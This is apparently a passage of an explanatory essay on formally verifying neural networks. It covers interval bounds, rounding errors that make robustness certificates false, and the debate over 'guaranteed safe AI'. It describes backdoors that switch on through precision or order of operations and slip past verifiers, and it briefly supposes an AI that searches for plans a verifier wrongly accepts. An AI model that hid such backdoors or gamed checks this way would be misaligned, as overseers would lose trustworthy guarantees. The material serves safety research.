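1. Interval arithmetic finds its upper bound by adding up the larger end value of each term.
2. The larger and smaller end values together add up to |−1| + |1| = 2.
3. No term's smaller end value is above its value at x = 0, so the smaller values add up to at most |0| = 0.
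4. The larger values therefore add up to at least 2.

The true maximum is 1, so interval arithmetic overestimates it by a factor of at least two, regardless of the weights or the number of neurons in the layer.

A second hidden layer can fix this bound. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) also computes |x|, and interval arithmetic finds its exact range, 0 to 1. But for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, interval arithmetic still gives 0 to 1, when the true range is 0 to 0.5. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

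A theorem by Baader and colleagues shows that, for any continuous function on a box, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. That network may have to be very large, and training may not find it. Splitting the input set can also tighten the bounds. For example, interval arithmetic on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the simplest version of |x|, is exact on each side of zero.

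### Transformers and language models

The largest network in the main track of the 2026 competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Language models can have hundreds of billions, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. A model with 300 billion would be more than 2,000 times larger than VGGNet-16. The gap is much wider for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, because the competition's vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, about four million times fewer than the 300-billion-parameter model. Ladner and colleagues list another benchmark, cGAN, that includes vision transformers and has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary.

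A network's size alone does not rule out a proof, however. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports image classifiers with over a billion parameters and robustness guarantees based on Lipschitz constants. For most networks, multiplying the layers' constants together gives a bound too large to be useful. If each of 50 layers could double a change in its input, the product would be about 10¹⁵. *LipNeXt* uses *orthogonal* weights, which act like rotations and reflections and leave distances unchanged, so those layers contribute a factor of exactly 1 however many there are.

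This works because the network was designed to make the guarantee provable. It leaves out attention, which has no straightforward Lipschitz bound because it multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input. Even the simplest such product, x · x, has a slope of 2x, which is at most 2 for inputs between 0 and 1 but reaches 200 for inputs up to 100. Existing language models use attention in every layer or nearly every layer, and they were not trained to be easy to bound.

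Text also makes it hard to choose a useful input set. A proof about one prompt is easy because one can run the model on it. But there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An input set made of small changes to the numbers that represent one prompt covers almost none of these, and many of the changed numbers do not correspond to any text.

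In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained very small, one-layer transformers to pick out the largest of a few numbers, then tried to prove how accurate they were. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this would be impossible for a larger task.

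"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" looks for shorter proofs based on how the model works. The models it studies attend mostly to the largest number in the input and copy that number to the output. A proof can check each of these steps over small groups of numbers instead of every full combination. This gives a lower bound on accuracy with less computation than running every input. The paper tests 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

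This is a true accuracy guarantee, which is possible because a formula gives the correct answer for every input. The main difficulty was small errors in the model's calculations that followed no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these worst-case errors add up. A language model has far more steps in which they could accumulate, and there is no formula for the correct reply. Dolcetti and colleagues add that many recent models are closed-source, which prevents outsiders from attempting such proofs.

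### Rounding and the order of operations

A proof can also be correct about the network's formula and false about the program that runs it. Most programs for neural networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In this format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

Suppose a program calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 in single precision. If it works from left to right, it adds 1, rounds back to 16,777,216, and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1. A verification tool that subtracts first would calculate an interval from 1 to 1, with no rounding needed, and this interval does not contain the 0 that a program gets by adding first.

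The order of arithmetic operations can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. The file that describes the network does not specify this order. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation of the ONNX file format described convolution in one sentence, with no formula.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs caused by rounding. They took images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had certified as robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then made tiny random changes to a nearby image, looking for a version that made the real program give a different answer. Across 64 images and five ways of running the network, they found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of calculating convolutions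 on a graphics card, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of them.

These images were unusually close to the limit of what the verifier could certify. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines more ordinary cases, using a certifier that leaves a wider margin. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained image networks and found them only when the permitted change was at most about two millionths. He found none among the test images at the usual limits on that change, between 0.141 and 0.3.

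Someone who controls the weights can do far more damage. Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer, then cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In floating point, the large numbers leave fewer digits for the small differences that determine the answer. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

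Szász and colleagues hid machine-dependent backdoors in neural networks. They added neurons that calculate sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of operations, and used these results to switch the network between normal and harmful behaviour. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a graphics card processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it processed one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the backdoor triggered by a change of precision. All ten also missed the hardest backdoor based on the order of operations, though none of the eight environments in the test triggered it.

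For a network from a trusted developer, rounding is usually a small risk compared with a faulty sensor or an inaccurate model of the vehicle. It becomes serious if the network's supplier may have tampered with it, or if the proof has almost no margin.

### Repairs for floating-point errors

Proving a slightly stricter requirement than the one claimed makes up for rounding error only if the error is proved to be smaller than the margin between the two. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 gives no guarantee, since nobody has shown that the rounding error is that small.

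Murray provides such a bound. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant can bound its effect. He therefore uses the Lipschitz constant for the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the floating-point output can differ from the exact one, over every permitted input. Each certificate must allow for both the change in the exact output and the rounding error. For handwritten digits, this reduces certified accuracy only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. For CIFAR-10, it falls from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, or to 27.52 per cent with extra measurements before deployment. The method takes milliseconds per image, but it certifies nothing in the 16-bit format and does not yet cover the mixed precision that many accelerator chips use.

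Another option is to fix the machine, software and order of operations, and make the verification tool follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is then sound. *TAO* (2025) notes that software that always calculates in the same order runs more slowly and takes considerable engineering work.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by deliberately rounding results. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and every implementation's error is less than 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest 0.01 removes the error, so every machine gives the same answer. Jia and Rinard suggest this for networks with coarse weights and activations, though researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

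Finally, a tool can verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes studies that write the network out in a programming language, usually C, and treat it as ordinary software. Murray reports that the networks in one benchmark for this approach have at most 170,000 parameters and that tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

For a fixed output range, clipping the output in the program's last step is a much simpler repair, because it keeps the output in range despite any rounding error or backdoor earlier in the network. But a backdoor could still cause the worst output in that range.

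### Requirements with no agreed formula

Even a perfect verifier can only check a property that someone has specified. At each step, a language model outputs a score for each token that could come next. A range proof could show that one token's score always stays below another's. To prove that the model does not deceive, someone would have to define which scores count as deceptive.

A proof about a model's output scores cannot show that its statements are true. When a model tells users in two houses that the back door is locked, the scores behind that sentence may be identical even if the door is locked in only one of them. Proving the sentence true requires knowing the state of the door, which is not in the network. Proving anything about deception is harder still, because a false statement can be an honest mistake. Most definitions of deception depend on what the speaker believes or intends,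 and researchers have not agreed on which numbers inside a model, if any, represent its beliefs.

"Causes no harm" has the same problem on a larger scale. A dose of medicine that helps an adult may kill a child, so the harm from an answer about dosage depends on who reads it and what they do next. People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit.

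Engineers could replace the requirement with something measurable. For example, they could train a second network to recognise deception from the main model's internal numbers, then try to prove that the model never produces an answer the second network would flag. The motorway study similarly used a second network to recognise bends in the road, but people could check whether the road bent by looking at a picture. Nobody has an equally reliable way to label deception, and the proof would be only as reliable as the labels.

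Some limits on what can be specified came from the tools' languages, and these are easier to fix. Cordeiro and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, the standard format for properties could refer to only one network at a time and could not refer to hidden neurons. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines in that format. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, supports multiple networks and nonlinear formulas. An engineer can now compare two networks directly, but would still need a definition of deception before writing it as a property.

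### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers think proof can still be central to controlling very capable AI, as long as it doesn't require verifying the AI's own network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

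The best argument for this design is that checking a solution can be far easier than finding it or understanding the system that found it. Suppose a huge, opaque AI designs a small controller for the lane-keeping vehicle and supplies an invariant set with it. A simple program can check that no permitted step leaves the set. If the check succeeds, the AI's size and trustworthiness don't matter. Undecidability and NP-completeness also matter less, because the AI can choose a controller that is easy to verify.

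Testing may fail when the AI is most capable. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) argues that such systems could find and exploit situations outside human experience, which no test set would contain. It points out that even Go programs far stronger than any human have surprising weaknesses. AI could do much of the work of writing models and proofs. AI agents now turn textbook proofs into Lean, which makes this more plausible than it was in 2023.

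Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof covers symbols, not the physical world. To prove that an AI will not help to cause a pandemic, for example, one would need a model of human biology and behaviour, and detailed data about the present state of both. Nobody has either. An AI that was better at proving theorems would not supply them, because they require knowledge of the world. Reading a proof about a physical machine is also not enough to check the machine, since its parts may be damaged or differ from the design.

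An AI that is trying to pass the check poses a further danger. An engineer meets errors in a model by accident, but an AI that searches millions of plans for one the verifier accepts may settle on a plan that passes only because the model is wrong.

Defenders can reply that the proposal asks for quantitative guarantees, which may be probabilities rather than certainties, and that a world model can allow for a range of possible behaviour, as the lane-keeping model does with wind. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. These replies work well where people understand the physics and can measure the errors. They are much weaker for a pandemic or a political manipulation campaign, where nobody knows how wide the range would have to be, and a range wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action.

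Dalrymple concedes that verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". For particular tasks, he proposes using such an AI to produce specifications and then solutions that people can certify. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about guarantees against every kind of harm, but it does not rule out narrower guarantees about a power grid or a vehicle.

Dalrymple wrote his case for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which then launched the Safeguarded AI programme. Work published in 2026 on large models in physical machines is still mostly at the planning stage. Zheng and colleagues recommend using such models to help build explicit descriptions of the scene and to suggest plans, but never to control the machine directly. Engineers would write contracts for the connections between components, prove what they can about the smaller parts, and keep a verified backup controller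 in charge of safety. This plan would let them use a large model without proving anything about its network. However, an object missing from the scene description would also be missing from every proof based on it, and Zheng and colleagues list keeping the description faithful to the real scene among the unsolved problems.
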